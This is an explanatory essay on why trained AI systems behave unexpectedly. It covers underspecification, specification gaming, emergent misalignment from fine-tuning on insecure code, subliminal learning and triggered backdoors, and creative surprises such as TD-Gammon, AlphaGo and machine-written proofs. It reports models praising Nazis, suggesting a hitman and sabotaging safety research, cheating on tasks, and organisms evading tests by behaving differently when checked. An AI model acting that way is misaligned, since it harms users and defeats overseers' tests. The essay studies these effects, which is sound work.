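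## Why do trained systems do things nobody foresaw?

Trained systems surprise their designers mainly because training does not determine how they will behave in situations it did not cover. Many rules can fit the same training data, and the designer does not choose which one the system learns. Some rules earn a high score in a way she did not intend, and others have side effects in areas she never thought to test. Even a system whose rules she knows can surprise her once it runs for a long time or alongside other systems.

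### Underspecification

Training is *underspecified* when several rules fit the training data equally well but disagree elsewhere. In 2020 Alexander D'Amour and colleagues, most of them at Google, illustrated this with an epidemic. Early on, when almost everybody can still catch the disease, the number of infected people grows roughly as

*I*(*t*) = *I*<sub>0</sub>e<sup>(β − γ)*t*</sup>

where *I*<sub>0</sub> is the number infected at the start, β is the rate at which an infected person infects others, and γ is the rate at which infected people recover. Early case counts reveal only the difference between β and γ. A forecaster who guesses 0.3 and 0.1 per day will fit them exactly as well as one who guesses 0.5 and 0.3. But in the standard model, the first guess leads to a peak with 30% of the population infected at once, and the second to a peak of 9%.

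A neural network has far more adjustable numbers than this, so its training data leave far more undetermined. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. They were almost equally accurate on ordinary test photographs, but when the researchers pixelated the photographs, some were much more accurate than others. The team found similar differences among systems that detect eye disease from photographs of the retina when the photographs came from a type of camera missing from the training data.

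A designer can't tell such classifiers apart with the usual test, or with a larger test of the same kind. She can test them on pixelated photographs, but only if she thinks of pixelation beforehand.

### Specification gaming

*Specification gaming* means scoring well on the objective as written while missing what the designer wanted. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players are supposed to finish the race, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course, and OpenAI used the points as the reward. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the program scored about 20% more on average than human players.

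A machine of the kind Ashby described selects strategies by their results. If its test measures only points, a cheat rates as high as a clever strategy with the same score.

Training can also make a rare cheat common quickly. Suppose a system cheats in one attempt in a thousand, cheating earns twice the reward of honest work, and each round of training multiplies the odds of a strategy in proportion to its reward. The odds of cheating then double every round. After five rounds the system cheats in 3% of attempts, after ten in about half, and after fifteen in 97%. A designer who reads a hundred attempts before training starts will probably see no cheating.

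Cheating makes performance hard to measure as well as hard to predict. If a model solves 60 of 100 test problems without cheating and cheats on another 25, its score is 60% if the tester counts cheating as failure, 85% if she counts it as success, and 80% if she drops those 25 problems. Someone could correctly forecast that the model would solve 60 problems without cheating and still miss the published score by 25 points.

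Designers have known about specification gaming for years, so they can expect a system to find loopholes. But, as with Turing's errors of conclusion, they can't tell in advance which ones.

### Six thousand pieces of insecure code

*Emergent misalignment* is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow dataset. In *Finding Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley explains that his team discovered it while investigating whether a model that had learned to write insecure code could report that it did so. OpenAI's automatic check rejected the training file, so he removed the most suspicious examples until the file passed. He then happened to ask the model how aligned it was with human values, and it rated itself much lower than the original model had. A colleague suggested checking whether this was true. The model refused to give a recipe for napalm, but when they asked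 for its thoughts about humans and AI, it eventually gave a clearly misaligned answer.

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with code. Each answer consisted only of code with a security flaw, such as a setting that lets anyone alter a file, and nothing in the data mentioned the flaw. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time.

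The team then asked it eight questions that had nothing to do with code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A separate copy of GPT-4o rated each answer from 0 to 100 for how well it fitted human values. The team discarded incoherent answers and counted the rest as misaligned if they scored below 30. The original model never gave a misaligned answer, but the fine-tuned model did 20% of the time. It praised Nazis, claimed that AI should enslave humans, and suggested hiring a hitman to a user who was fed up with her husband.

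To find out what in the data was responsible, the team trained three other versions of the model:

- one on the same requests with secure code
- one on the same insecure code, but with users who asked for it, for example to teach a class on computer security
- one on answers that comply with harmful requests, a known way to "jailbreak" a model

None of these became misaligned in the way the insecure-code model did. The jailbroken model helped with harmful requests but otherwise behaved fairly well, whereas the insecure-code model usually refused harmful requests but gave harmful advice to people who hadn't asked for it. The version with the security class is the most informative because its answers were identical to those in the original dataset, which means the code alone cannot have caused the misalignment.

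The team also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 14,927 sequences of numbers from a model instructed to be "evil and misaligned". They left the instructions out of the training data. The sequences often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. This fine-tuning also produced misalignment, most strongly when the test questions were formatted like the training data.

The rates depend heavily on the model and the dataset. The table combines the team's figures with later results the team quotes in the journal's *Peer Review File*. The figure for Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model from Alibaba, comes from the online discussion of the original 2025 paper, *Emergent Misalignment*, by Betley, Tan and colleagues.

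| Model | Fine-tuned on | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | nothing further | 0% |
| GPT-4o | insecure code | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 | insecure code | about 50% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | insecure code | about 5% |
| GPT-4.1 | bad medical advice | 48% |
| Qwen3-32B | bad medical advice | 18% |
| Qwen3-32B | bad legal advice | 5% |

Underspecification explains part of this. The training data show the model doing nothing except writing code, so they fit a narrow rule (write insecure code and behave well otherwise) and a broad rule (be harmful in general) equally well. If the data are equally probable under both rules, Bayes' theorem gives

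P(broad | data) / P(narrow | data) = P(broad) / P(narrow)

and whichever rule was more probable before fine-tuning remains so afterwards. Owain Evans, who supervised the research, makes a similar argument in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*. An assistant that is malicious about Python and kind about everything else would be a very strange character, and the text on which the model was trained contains hardly anyone like that. A generally malicious character is much more familiar.

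Another of the team's experiments supports this account. They trained a model to write insecure code when a request contained a trigger and secure code otherwise. The broad rule no longer fitted the data, and the model was misaligned only when the trigger was present.

But the argument does not explain why GPT-4o still behaved well 80% of the time, or why the effect was very weak with 2,000 examples, which fit both rules as well as 6,000 do. Evans acknowledges that nobody has a full explanation, although researchers have found internal features, including a "toxic persona", that help cause the effect.

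### Did anyone expect it?

Before publication, the team gave researchers a long list of possible experimental results that included the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising. Evans calls this "a little survey", so it is weak evidence about the field as a whole. But the researchers answered without knowing what had happened, which is a great advantage over asking them afterwards, because people who know a result easily convince themselves that they would have guessed it. One early reader of the paper said in a single sentence that it was surprising and that it seemed obvious in hindsight.

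The supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* says that, to the team's knowledge, nobody had predicted this type of behaviour. At least one reader had suspected that maliciousness might generalise, but did not expect it to extend to Nazism.

The journal's referees disagreed about how surprising the result was. One found it very surprising that training on insecure code led to hatred of humans. Another was unsurprised, because earlier research had found that a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses harmful requests, so a narrow dataset could easily undo refusals everywhere. But lost refusals don't explain the result, because a model without them should comply with harmful requests, and the insecure-code model still refused most of them.

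The same referee also argued that the model had inferred a hidden objective from the code and carried it over to ordinary conversation. That is more plausible, though Betley's team replies that the harmful answers are too varied to suggest any objective. Researchers already knew that trained systems sometimes generalise in unintended ways, so they could reasonably have given some probability to a harmful side effect of this training, but they would have found it much harder to guess that the model would suggest leading Nazis as dinner guests.

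### How solid is the effect?

The best-known rates of misaligned answers come from eight questions that the team selected. A critic commenting on *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 follow-up, complained that all of the most striking results involved such selection. The team had also fixed 48 other questions in advance. A referee pointed out that on these, every model except GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 3% of the time or less. The team replied that GPT-4.1 had much higher rates on the same questions.

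The follow-up paper, *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, makes a stronger case for the effect. Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained models on datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous tips for extreme sports. This produced misalignment rates of up to 40%, and the effect appeared in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. In one 48-layer model, a small adjustment to a single layer produced a rate of over 20%. So a designer can't assume that a small change to the weights will have a small effect on behaviour.

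The scoring method also affects the result. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored the same set of answers while varying the judge and whether a score exactly on the threshold counted as misaligned. The share of answers counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. A designer who compares two studies could therefore mistake a difference in scoring for a difference between models.

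Gupta and colleagues also fine-tuned a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on data that was odd but harmless. Of its coherent answers, 5.88% were misaligned after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences and 4.52% after training on toilet humour. Some of the misalignment in other experiments may therefore come from training on anything unusual. But we can't subtract these figures from GPT-4o's 20%, because they come from a different model. A designer could read every example in such a dataset, find nothing harmful to remove, and still train a model that sometimes gives misaligned answers.

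*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) echoes in its title the argument by Schaeffer and colleagues that emergent abilities were an artefact of measurement. Rao and colleagues fine-tuned a model alternately on risky and sound financial advice. At first, 40 examples of sound advice seemed to cure the misalignment caused by the risky advice, and further risky advice did not bring it back. They then noticed that the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, the rapid cure largely disappeared, and they could misalign the model again.

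The cure was therefore the main thing that proved illusory in this study. Rao and colleagues did reproduce emergent misalignment, although they worked mostly with one model and one dataset. They say their findings do not show that emergent misalignment is absent, but they conclude that earlier work may have overestimated how robust it is.

The broadest test so far comes from Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery, with 3,202 test items. For each dataset they left out any item on the same subject as the training data. They measured the change in each behaviour as

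Δ = (*r*<sub>after</sub> − *r*<sub>before</sub>) / (1 − *r*<sub>before</sub>)

where *r* is the rate of the behaviour, so that 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. The formula makes changes look large when the behaviour was already common. For example, an increase from 60% to 77% gets the same score as an increase from 0% to 42.5%. This matters most for deception, which was already common before fine-tuning.

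The average change ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. This conflicts with the claim by Betley and colleagues that larger models are more susceptible. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, and suggest that their fine-tuning method may have had little effect on Qwen3.8's unusual architecture. Part of Ministral's result may also be due to lost ability. Still, a designer could not have predicted well from size alone how these models would react.

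Their control models were fine-tuned on the same requests with good answers and showed almost no change, so fine-tuning itself is not the cause. Gupta and colleagues' harmless datasets do not contradict this, because the answers in them were peculiar. Domingues and colleagues also found that insecure code produced a misalignment rate of zero on the original eight questions, averaged over their models, while discrimination rose by 0.18 on their scale, so testing with only those questions would not have revealed any change.

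Few companies would deliberately train a model on insecure code, but Evans describes more realistic cases. Researchers at Anthropic trained a Claude model on programming tasks, some of which allowed it to cheat. It learned to cheat and then became misaligned in ways that had nothing to do with programming. When they used it to help with safety research in a real codebase, it sometimes tried to sabotage the work. So specification gaming can lead to emergent misalignment. OpenAI found a narrower effect when it trained models to cheat on real programming tasks. The models deceived more and sabotaged oversight more, but they did not become broadly misaligned.

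Ordinary datasets usually contain only a few bad examples, which may offer some protection. According to the replies to the referees, OpenAI researchers found that insecure code had to make up 75% of a mixed dataset to cause misalignment, but bad medical advice had to make up only 25%. A designer would therefore have to know which kind of mistake her data contained before deciding how much of it was safe.

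Examples in a prompt may also cause misalignment, without any training. Betley and colleagues saw none when they put 256 examples of insecure code in a model's prompt, but *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* (Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues, 2026) reports that narrow examples can produce it. If so, users could accidentally cause misalignment after a model is released.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

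In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues found that one model can pass a trait to another through data that seems unrelated to the trait, which they called *subliminal learning*. In one experiment they told a model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They kept only plain lists of numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy named the owl over 60% of the time, compared with 12% before fine-tuning. Misalignment spread the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The effect mostly disappeared when the two models were built from different base models.

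A short calculation shows why a shared origin matters. Suppose both models start with the same weights, and training changes the first model's weights by a small amount Δ. Its outputs on some set of inputs then change by about *J*Δ, where *J* is a table of how strongly each output depends on each weight. If the second model takes one small training step towards imitating those outputs, its own weights change by η*J*<sup>T</sup>*J*Δ, where η is the step size. The overlap between the two changes is

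Δ · (η*J*<sup>T</sup>*J*Δ) = η|*J*Δ|<sup>2</sup>

which is never negative. The second model therefore never moves away from the first, whatever the inputs are about, and it usually moves closer. With different starting weights, the two models have different tables and the argument fails. It also covers only one small step, whereas real fine-tuning takes many.

This is a practical problem because designers often use one model to write training data for another. Reading the data won't reveal the preference for owls. A reader would also miss the problem in a different dataset Evans mentions, which contains 90 facts that are harmless on their own but together match Hitler's biography. Subliminal learning is easier to anticipate when a designer knows which model wrote her data, because she can check whether that model shares an origin with the one she is training. She can't check this if she downloaded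 the data from a source that doesn't record who or what wrote it.

### Long tasks and other systems

A system that behaves well in short tests may cause trouble in a long task. If each step independently has a one-in-10,000 chance of being harmful, a task of ten steps has about a 0.1% chance of including a harmful step, and a task of 5,000 steps has about a 39% chance. In practice the steps are not independent, because the system's earlier actions shape its later inputs. After a few thousand steps, it may be working with files and notes it wrote itself, which may be unlike anything in its training data.

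Interaction between systems can cause surprises even when each one is extremely simple. In 2011 two Amazon sellers used automatic pricing for *The Making of a Fly*, a biology book. One program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, presumably to be the cheapest. The second set its price at about 1.2706 times the first's, perhaps because its owner did not have the book and planned to buy a copy if somebody ordered one. Each full round of updates multiplied both prices by

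0.9983 × 1.2706 ≈ 1.268

At that rate, a price of $100 passes $23 million after 52 rounds, and the book's price did pass $23 million before anyone stepped in.

Neither program learned anything or malfunctioned. Either seller could have foreseen the result with simple arithmetic, but only by knowing the other's rule. The designer of a learning machine may not know her own system's rule, let alone those of the systems it will interact with. The number of possible interactions also grows quickly with the number of systems. Ten systems form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. If the systems are all copies of one model, she has fewer rules to understand, but a single flaw can affect every copy at once.

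### What testing before release can foresee

Testing can reveal a rare behaviour if the tester knows what to look for and asks often enough. One of the questions that exposed emergent misalignment is about humans and AI, and the model gives a misaligned answer to it only about 5% of the time. A tester who asks it once has about a 95% chance of seeing nothing wrong, but asking it 60 times reduces that chance to about 5%.

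For much rarer behaviour, she can use the method of Jones and colleagues, which extrapolates from the worst queries in a small test. It draws on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events. In effect Jones and colleagues assume that the surprisal of the unwanted output on the worst of *n* queries follows

*s*(*n*) = *cn*<sup>−*k*</sup>

where *c* and *k* are constants fitted to the sample. Every tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore multiplies the surprisal by the same factor.

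Suppose, with invented figures, that the worst of 100 queries has a surprisal of 20 bits and the worst of 1,000 has 16 bits. If surprisal is multiplied by 0.8 with each tenfold increase in queries, the forecast for a million queries is 16 × 0.8<sup>3</sup>, or about 8.2 bits. The forecast chance of the unwanted output on the worst query rises from one in 65,536 at 1,000 queries to about one in 290 at a million. If the true factor is 0.75, the chance at a million queries is about one in 108, nearly three times the forecast. Any long extrapolation of this kind is just as sensitive to small errors in the trend.

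The forecast also depends on test queries that resemble real ones. If a model misbehaves only after a trigger that never appears in the test, the worst queries in the sample provide no evidence of that misbehavior. Betley and colleagues built such a model on purpose, but one can also arise by accident. Evans mentions a "conditional" form of misalignment in connection with the security-class control, and Domingues and colleagues cite research in which attempts to remove emergent misalignment only hid it. The models passed the standard tests but still misbehaved in contexts that triggered the misalignment.

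The method's main limit, which scaling laws share, is that a tester has to name a behaviour before she can forecast it. Nobody would have thought to measure how often a programming assistant praised Hitler until Betley's team found the effect by accident. Domingues and colleagues reduce this problem by testing for eight kinds of behaviour, but they chose them partly because other researchers had already found them worth testing.

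Before releasing a new model, a company can test it on requests that real users sent to earlier ones, which can include questions that no tester would have written. Common requests then also count for more than rare ones, as they do in actual use. Somebody still has to recognise a bad answer, which is hard when the harm comes from a subtle flaw in a page of code. Old requests also can't include the ones that people will make only after they discover what the new model can do.

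## When is surprising behaviour worth having?

Surprising behaviour is worth having when someone can check the result without knowing how the system found it, and when a bad result would do little harm. If a designer could foresee everything her system would produce, it would save her time but give her no new ideas. That is fine for payroll software or car brakes, where nobody wants new ideas, but it is a serious shortcoming in a system meant to design machines or prove theorems.

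### New, surprising and valuable

In *Creativity and Artificial Intelligence* (1998), the philosopher Margaret Boden calls an idea creative if it is new, surprising and valuable. A page of random letters is almost certainly new, but it has no value. A computer that multiplies two 100-digit numbers for the first time gives a new and perhaps useful answer, but the method is so familiar that the answer isn't surprising in her sense.

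Boden also distinguishes ideas that are new to a particular person from ideas that are new in history. The distinction mattered in October 2025, when an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the website listing the problems called a problem "open" if the person running it did not know a solution. GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed, which were useful and new to him but not new to mathematics.

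A stricter standard is whether the designer can explain the behaviour. Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001), in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, complain that Turing's imitation game encourages programmers to build machines that trick the judge. A machine passes their Lovelace Test only if it produces something that is not a hardware fluke and its designer cannot explain how it did so. Lifeboat Foundation's *Machines with Minds?* stresses that failing to anticipate the output is not enough, because programs often do things that nobody anticipated but the programmer can explain afterwards.

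The difficulty is deciding what counts as accounting for an output. A designer with the weights and unlimited time can trace every multiplication that led to it, so if that counts, no ordinary program could ever pass. If she has to give an account that a person can follow, today's neural networks pass all the time, including when they make silly mistakes.

The test also seems to measure the wrong thing. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) collects stories from researchers who "evolve" programs and designs by copying the best candidates, changing them at random and selecting again. One of these researchers, Adrian Thompson, evolved an electronic circuit that could tell a high-frequency signal from a lower one. When he disabled parts with no connection to the main circuit, it worked less well, apparently because of a subtle electromagnetic effect. The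 circuit is baffling, but a device for telling two signals apart does not become more original because its designer can't explain it.

Another case in the collection looks creative even though it has a full explanation. Researchers evolved digital organisms, small programs that compete to reproduce, to follow a trail of nutrients. The organisms lost points for leaving the trail and could not sense where it ended, so the researchers thought even the best possible organism would take one step too many. One organism got a perfect score by counting its steps and stopping exactly at the end.

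In 2014 Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech proposed Lovelace 2.0 as a replacement for the original Lovelace test. Slashdot's *Upgrading the Turing Test* reports that a machine passes his version if it creates a suitable kind of artwork that meets constraints set by a human evaluator. The evaluator checks the result, and the designer no longer has to be ignorant of how the machine produced it. Meeting constraints may not prove that the machine has a mind, as a defender of the original test could reply, but someone who needs a good idea has no reason to reject one because she understands where it came from.

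### Moves that experts copied

The backgammon program TD-Gammon, built by Gerald Tesauro at IBM, changed how people play a game they thought they understood. A neural network looked at a position and estimated how likely each side was to win, and whether it would win a single or double stake. It chose the moves for both players, starting with random weights, so its early games could last thousands of moves. Like Samuel's checkers program, it adjusted its weights to bring each estimate closer to a later, better-informed one. In Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, the rule for each output is

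*w*<sub>*t*+1</sub> − *w*<sub>*t*</sub> = α(*Y*<sub>*t*+1</sub> − *Y*<sub>*t*</sub>) Σ<sub>*k*=1…*t*</sub> λ<sup>*t*−*k*</sup>∇*Y*<sub>*k*</sub>

where *w* stands for the weights, *Y*<sub>*t*</sub> is the estimate at move *t*, and α sets the size of the adjustment. ∇*Y*<sub>*k*</sub> is the direction in which changing the weights raises the estimate at move *k*, and λ sets how much of the correction reaches earlier estimates. With λ at 0.7, an estimate from three moves back gets about a third of the correction. At the end of the game, the actual result takes the place of the next estimate.

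For about thirty years, nearly all backgammon experts played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by "slotting", moving a single checker to a valuable point and hoping the opponent does not hit it. A fifth of all games start with one of these rolls. In 1992 the former world champion Bill Robertie published an analysis by TD-Gammon that found it better to "split" the two checkers furthest back. A few leading players tried splitting and won tournaments, and by 1995 slotting had almost vanished from tournament play.

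TD-Gammon also differed from experts on a position from the 1988 World Cup. Joe Sylvester, then the highest-rated player in the world, had rolled a double four and made the obvious play, which three world-class commentators approved. The program's top choice used half of the roll to advance the two back checkers, which it estimated was worth nearly a tenth of a point more per game.

The program's estimates would have been weak evidence for this, since Tesauro says they were commonly wrong by a tenth of a point or more. It could still choose good moves because its errors were similar for similar positions. Experts relied on *rollouts*, in which a computer plays a position to the end several thousand times with different dice and averages the results. If the result of one game typically varies by about 1.3 points, luck shifts a comparison of two moves by about 0.18 points after 100 games each,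 and by less than 0.03 points after 5,000. A gain of a tenth of a point would therefore be hard to detect after 100 games but clear after 5,000.

TD-Gammon chose the moves in the rollouts, so any blind spot it had could affect the result. Tesauro recognised this but reported that even weaker programs gave reliable rollouts for most positions. Later, stronger programs have rated the two plays about equal for a 2-1, but have still rated the split higher for the other two rolls. So the check was imperfect but good enough to correct the experts. People also didn't need a theory of why the program's moves worked. They developed one later, when they concluded that they had undervalued one of the points it tended to hold.

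A famous surprising move came in March 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo played Go against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. At move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo put a stone on the fifth line from the edge, which professionals thought gave the opponent too much territory. Michael Redmond, a professional commentating on the match, called it a very strange move, and his fellow commentator thought it was a mistake. Fan Hui, a professional whom AlphaGo had beaten months earlier, said no human would play it, then called it beautiful. Lee took more than ten minutes to reply. AlphaGo won the game, and the match by four games to one.

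DeepMind had trained part of AlphaGo to predict human moves, and this part put the chance of a human playing move 37 at about one in 10,000, a surprisal of 13.3 bits. A random choice among the roughly 325 empty points would have been more likely to produce the move, so the network had evidently learned that people avoid such moves.

Most moves that experts avoid are bad, so the low probability is not evidence that the move was good. AlphaGo played it because its search through possible continuations rated it highly. In the fourth game, Lee played a move that AlphaGo gave a similarly tiny probability, and AlphaGo replied badly and lost.

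A single win cannot show that a move was good either, because Lee might have lost anyway. Move 37 had less support at the time than TD-Gammon's opening plays, but the case for it grew as professionals studied the game and tried similar moves. Delacroix, writing for the Ada Lovelace Institute, points out that the public could not see what was odd about the move and was surprised only that a machine had surprised the experts.

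### Surprises that an observer can learn from

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, try to define a system that keeps producing surprises of the useful kind. They call a system *open-ended* for an observer if its outputs are both novel and learnable. Let ℓ(*t*, *T*) be the penalty for the observer's forecast of output number *T* when she has seen only the first *t* outputs. Surprisal is one possible penalty. The system is novel if

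for every *t* and every *T* > *t*, some later *T*′ has E[ℓ(*t*, *T*′)] > E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)]

so that if she stops learning, there is always something harder to predict further ahead. It is learnable if

for every *t* < *t*′ < *T*, E[ℓ(*t*′, *T*)] < E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)]

so that seeing more of the history always makes a given future output easier to predict.

Suppose an observer knows that a die is fair and has noticed that a sequence of numbers alternates between 1 and 2. The table gives her expected surprisal, in bits, for the die, the sequence and a research laboratory whose papers she reads. The figures for the laboratory are invented.

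| Sequence | Item 10, after seeing 5 | Item 100, after seeing 5 | Item 100, after seeing 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolls of a fair die | 2.58 | 2.58 | 2.58 |
| 1, 2, 1, 2, … | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Papers from a laboratory | 3 | 8 | 5 |

The die always surprises her by the same amount, so it is not novel, and watching it for longer does not help her predict it. The alternating sequence never surprises her. Only the laboratory is harder to predict further ahead and easier to predict as she reads more. Hughes and colleagues also consider a television that switches at random between unrelated kinds of noise. Each switch may be novel, but the observer can't learn to predict the next channel from earlier ones.

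The definition is so strict that a single paper that taught the reader nothing about a later one would disqualify the laboratory, and the researchers suggest a looser version that allows occasional failures. Whether a system counts as open-ended also depends on the observer. They count AlphaGo as open-ended for expert players, who can improve by studying it, but a weaker player may eventually stop learning from a program's moves. A language model trained on a fixed body of text is not open-ended for an observer who can model that text, although it may seem open-ended to a person with an ordinary memory.

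Boden's third condition, value, appears only indirectly. The observer's choice of penalty determines which features of an output she cares about predicting, but not whether the output does any good. A series of ever more ingenious computer viruses could qualify as open-ended. Learnability doesn't make a system reliable either. Hughes and colleagues note that researchers found how to beat strong Go programs with strategies simple enough for amateurs to learn.

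Novelty is a problem for a designer who has to approve a system in advance, because by definition her present forecasts will become less accurate for later outputs. Hughes and colleagues call such systems "increasingly unpredictable by design" and want people to be able to understand and direct them. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) adopts essentially the same definition and argues that safety must come before deployment. Learnability helps only an observer who keeps up with the outputs, and only when those outputs do no irreversible harm before she has learned from them.

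### Seven hundred manuscripts

Mathematics seems ideal for machines that surprise us, because anyone with enough skill can check a proof without knowing who or what wrote it. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems. The manuscripts include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known problem in computer science. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), some of the questions were so specific, or the answers so contrary to expert opinion, that several mathematicians suspected the model had posed the problems itself.

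Some of the proofs are also in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. If a Lean proof passes, its conclusion follows from its assumptions, however strange the proof is. But as noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) explains, a person must still read the formal statement to check that it expresses the intended claim. For example, a model could prove a theorem about all numbers with a certain property when no number has that property. Lean would accept the proof, but the theorem would be worthless. Lean also can't check whether a result is new or important.

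OpenAI's recent mathematical claims have had very different amounts of checking:

| Date | Claim | Check | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 10 Erdős problems solved | Comparison with published work | Solutions already existed |
| February 2026 | Attempts at 10 research problems | Expert review | At least 5 probably correct, 1 judged wrong |
| August 2026 | 10 results on old problems | Lean proofs for all 10 | Every step passed |
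| October 2026 | 372 families of results | Lean proofs for about 42% of main results | 3 manuscripts withdrawn and 14 revised |

OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that the correctness of the February attempts is hard to establish without expert review. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that the company had been confident in the attempt that reviewers later rejected. Quartz (2026) reports that the Lean files for the August results contained no uses of "sorry", which Lean users write in place of a missing step.

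The October release contains both kinds of result. If each family has one main result, about 156 of these results have a formal proof and about 216 do not. Retraction Watch reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) adds that the company revised fourteen others to repair proofs or clarify conditions. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but with some errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the proofs that nobody has put into Lean.

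News reports disagree on how much outside checking there has been. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reported that an advisory group of mathematicians had confirmed the breakthroughs, but International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported that the group has not endorsed them. The results without formal proofs are best treated as promising conjectures with detailed arguments until experts have read them.

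Reading the 216 results will take a long time. OpenAI says the average result took the equivalent of three hours of computing by ChatGPT Pro, so producing all of them would take about 27 days. If an expert needed a month to check each one, checking them all would take 18 years of work. A false proof harms nobody directly, but it wastes readers' time and can mislead anyone who builds on it.

People may also learn very little from a correct proof. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript about one of his favourite problems. In Hughes and colleagues' terms, the result is novel for him but not yet learnable. With a Lean proof, he would know that the theorem is true, which is valuable, but he might be no better at predicting or proving the next one.

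Even a perfect Lean proof does not show how much help the model had. OpenAI told Scientific American that a single AI agent wrote nearly every paper in response to a single prompt, but Sutherland advises treating such claims as unverified until other people can use the model. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve. Without them, mathematicians cannot estimate the model's chance of solving the next problem they give it.

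### When the check itself fails

In each of these successes, people could test the result without understanding how the machine reached it, by playing out a position or running a proof through Lean, and a failure meant a lost game or some wasted reading. Many of the inventions that Lehman and colleagues describe also fit this pattern. One team evolved gaits for a six-legged robot, looking for the fastest one for every combination of how often each foot touched the ground. They assumed the robot could not walk without any of its feet touching the ground, until the simulated robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. The team could confirm that this worked by watching the video.

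Babak Hodjat's team evolved a program to act as a multiplexer, a device that uses some of its inputs to select which of the others to pass on. The winning program seemed to have too few rules to do the job. The team suspected a bug in the scoring, so they tested the program on every possible input, and it was right every time. It needed fewer rules because it relied on the order in which the software applied them. Such a test is possible only for small problems. A multiplexer with three selecting inputs and eight others has just 2<sup>11</sup>, or 2,048, possible inputs.

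The same collection has many cases in which the check failed. Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, which almost immediately got nearly perfect scores in simulation. It was applying a force so large that the number overflowed and came out as zero, which the simulator scored as a very gentle landing. In another experiment, researchers scored programs by comparing their output with correct answers stored in files. One program deleted the files, and the test then gave perfect marks to that program and all the others.

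Lehman and colleagues chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions, so their collection can't show how often surprises are inventions rather than bugs. If inventions are rare, though, a check must be very accurate to separate them from bugs. Suppose 1% of candidates are good, and a check passes all of the good ones and 1% of the bad ones. Out of 10,000 candidates, it passes 100 good ones and 99 bad ones. A search makes this ratio worse because it keeps and copies whatever passes, which is how specification gaming spreads.

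Feldt's braking software did no harm because the failure happened in a simulator. He became suspicious of the quick success and found the error before anyone put the software in an aircraft. Testing where failure does little harm therefore protects people when the check is wrong, provided they keep looking for mistakes after the system passes.

Checking a system's behaviour can be hard when the system behaves differently during the check. Charles Ofria wanted to stop mutations from making his digital organisms reproduce faster. After each mutation, he tested the new organism on its own and eliminated it if it reproduced faster than its parent. Reproduction rates still rose. His test always used the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop reproducing whenever they received them. This could evolve without any intent to deceive, because the test eliminated only organisms that reproduced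 faster while being tested.

Ofria then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the normal environment. Certain tasks sped up the organisms' reproduction, and the organisms now evolved to perform them only some of the time. One that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could still reproduce faster afterwards. He solved the problem only when he began tracking reproduction rates in the normal environment and removing each new organism that would have reproduced faster than its ancestors.

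## Must learned behaviour be explained or predicted before it is used?

In the mid-1990s, a large research project trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. The most accurate models were neural networks. A less accurate one was a list of if-then rules that anyone could read, and one of its rules was that patients with a history of asthma were less likely than others to die of pneumonia. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes where this rule came from and what the project did about it.

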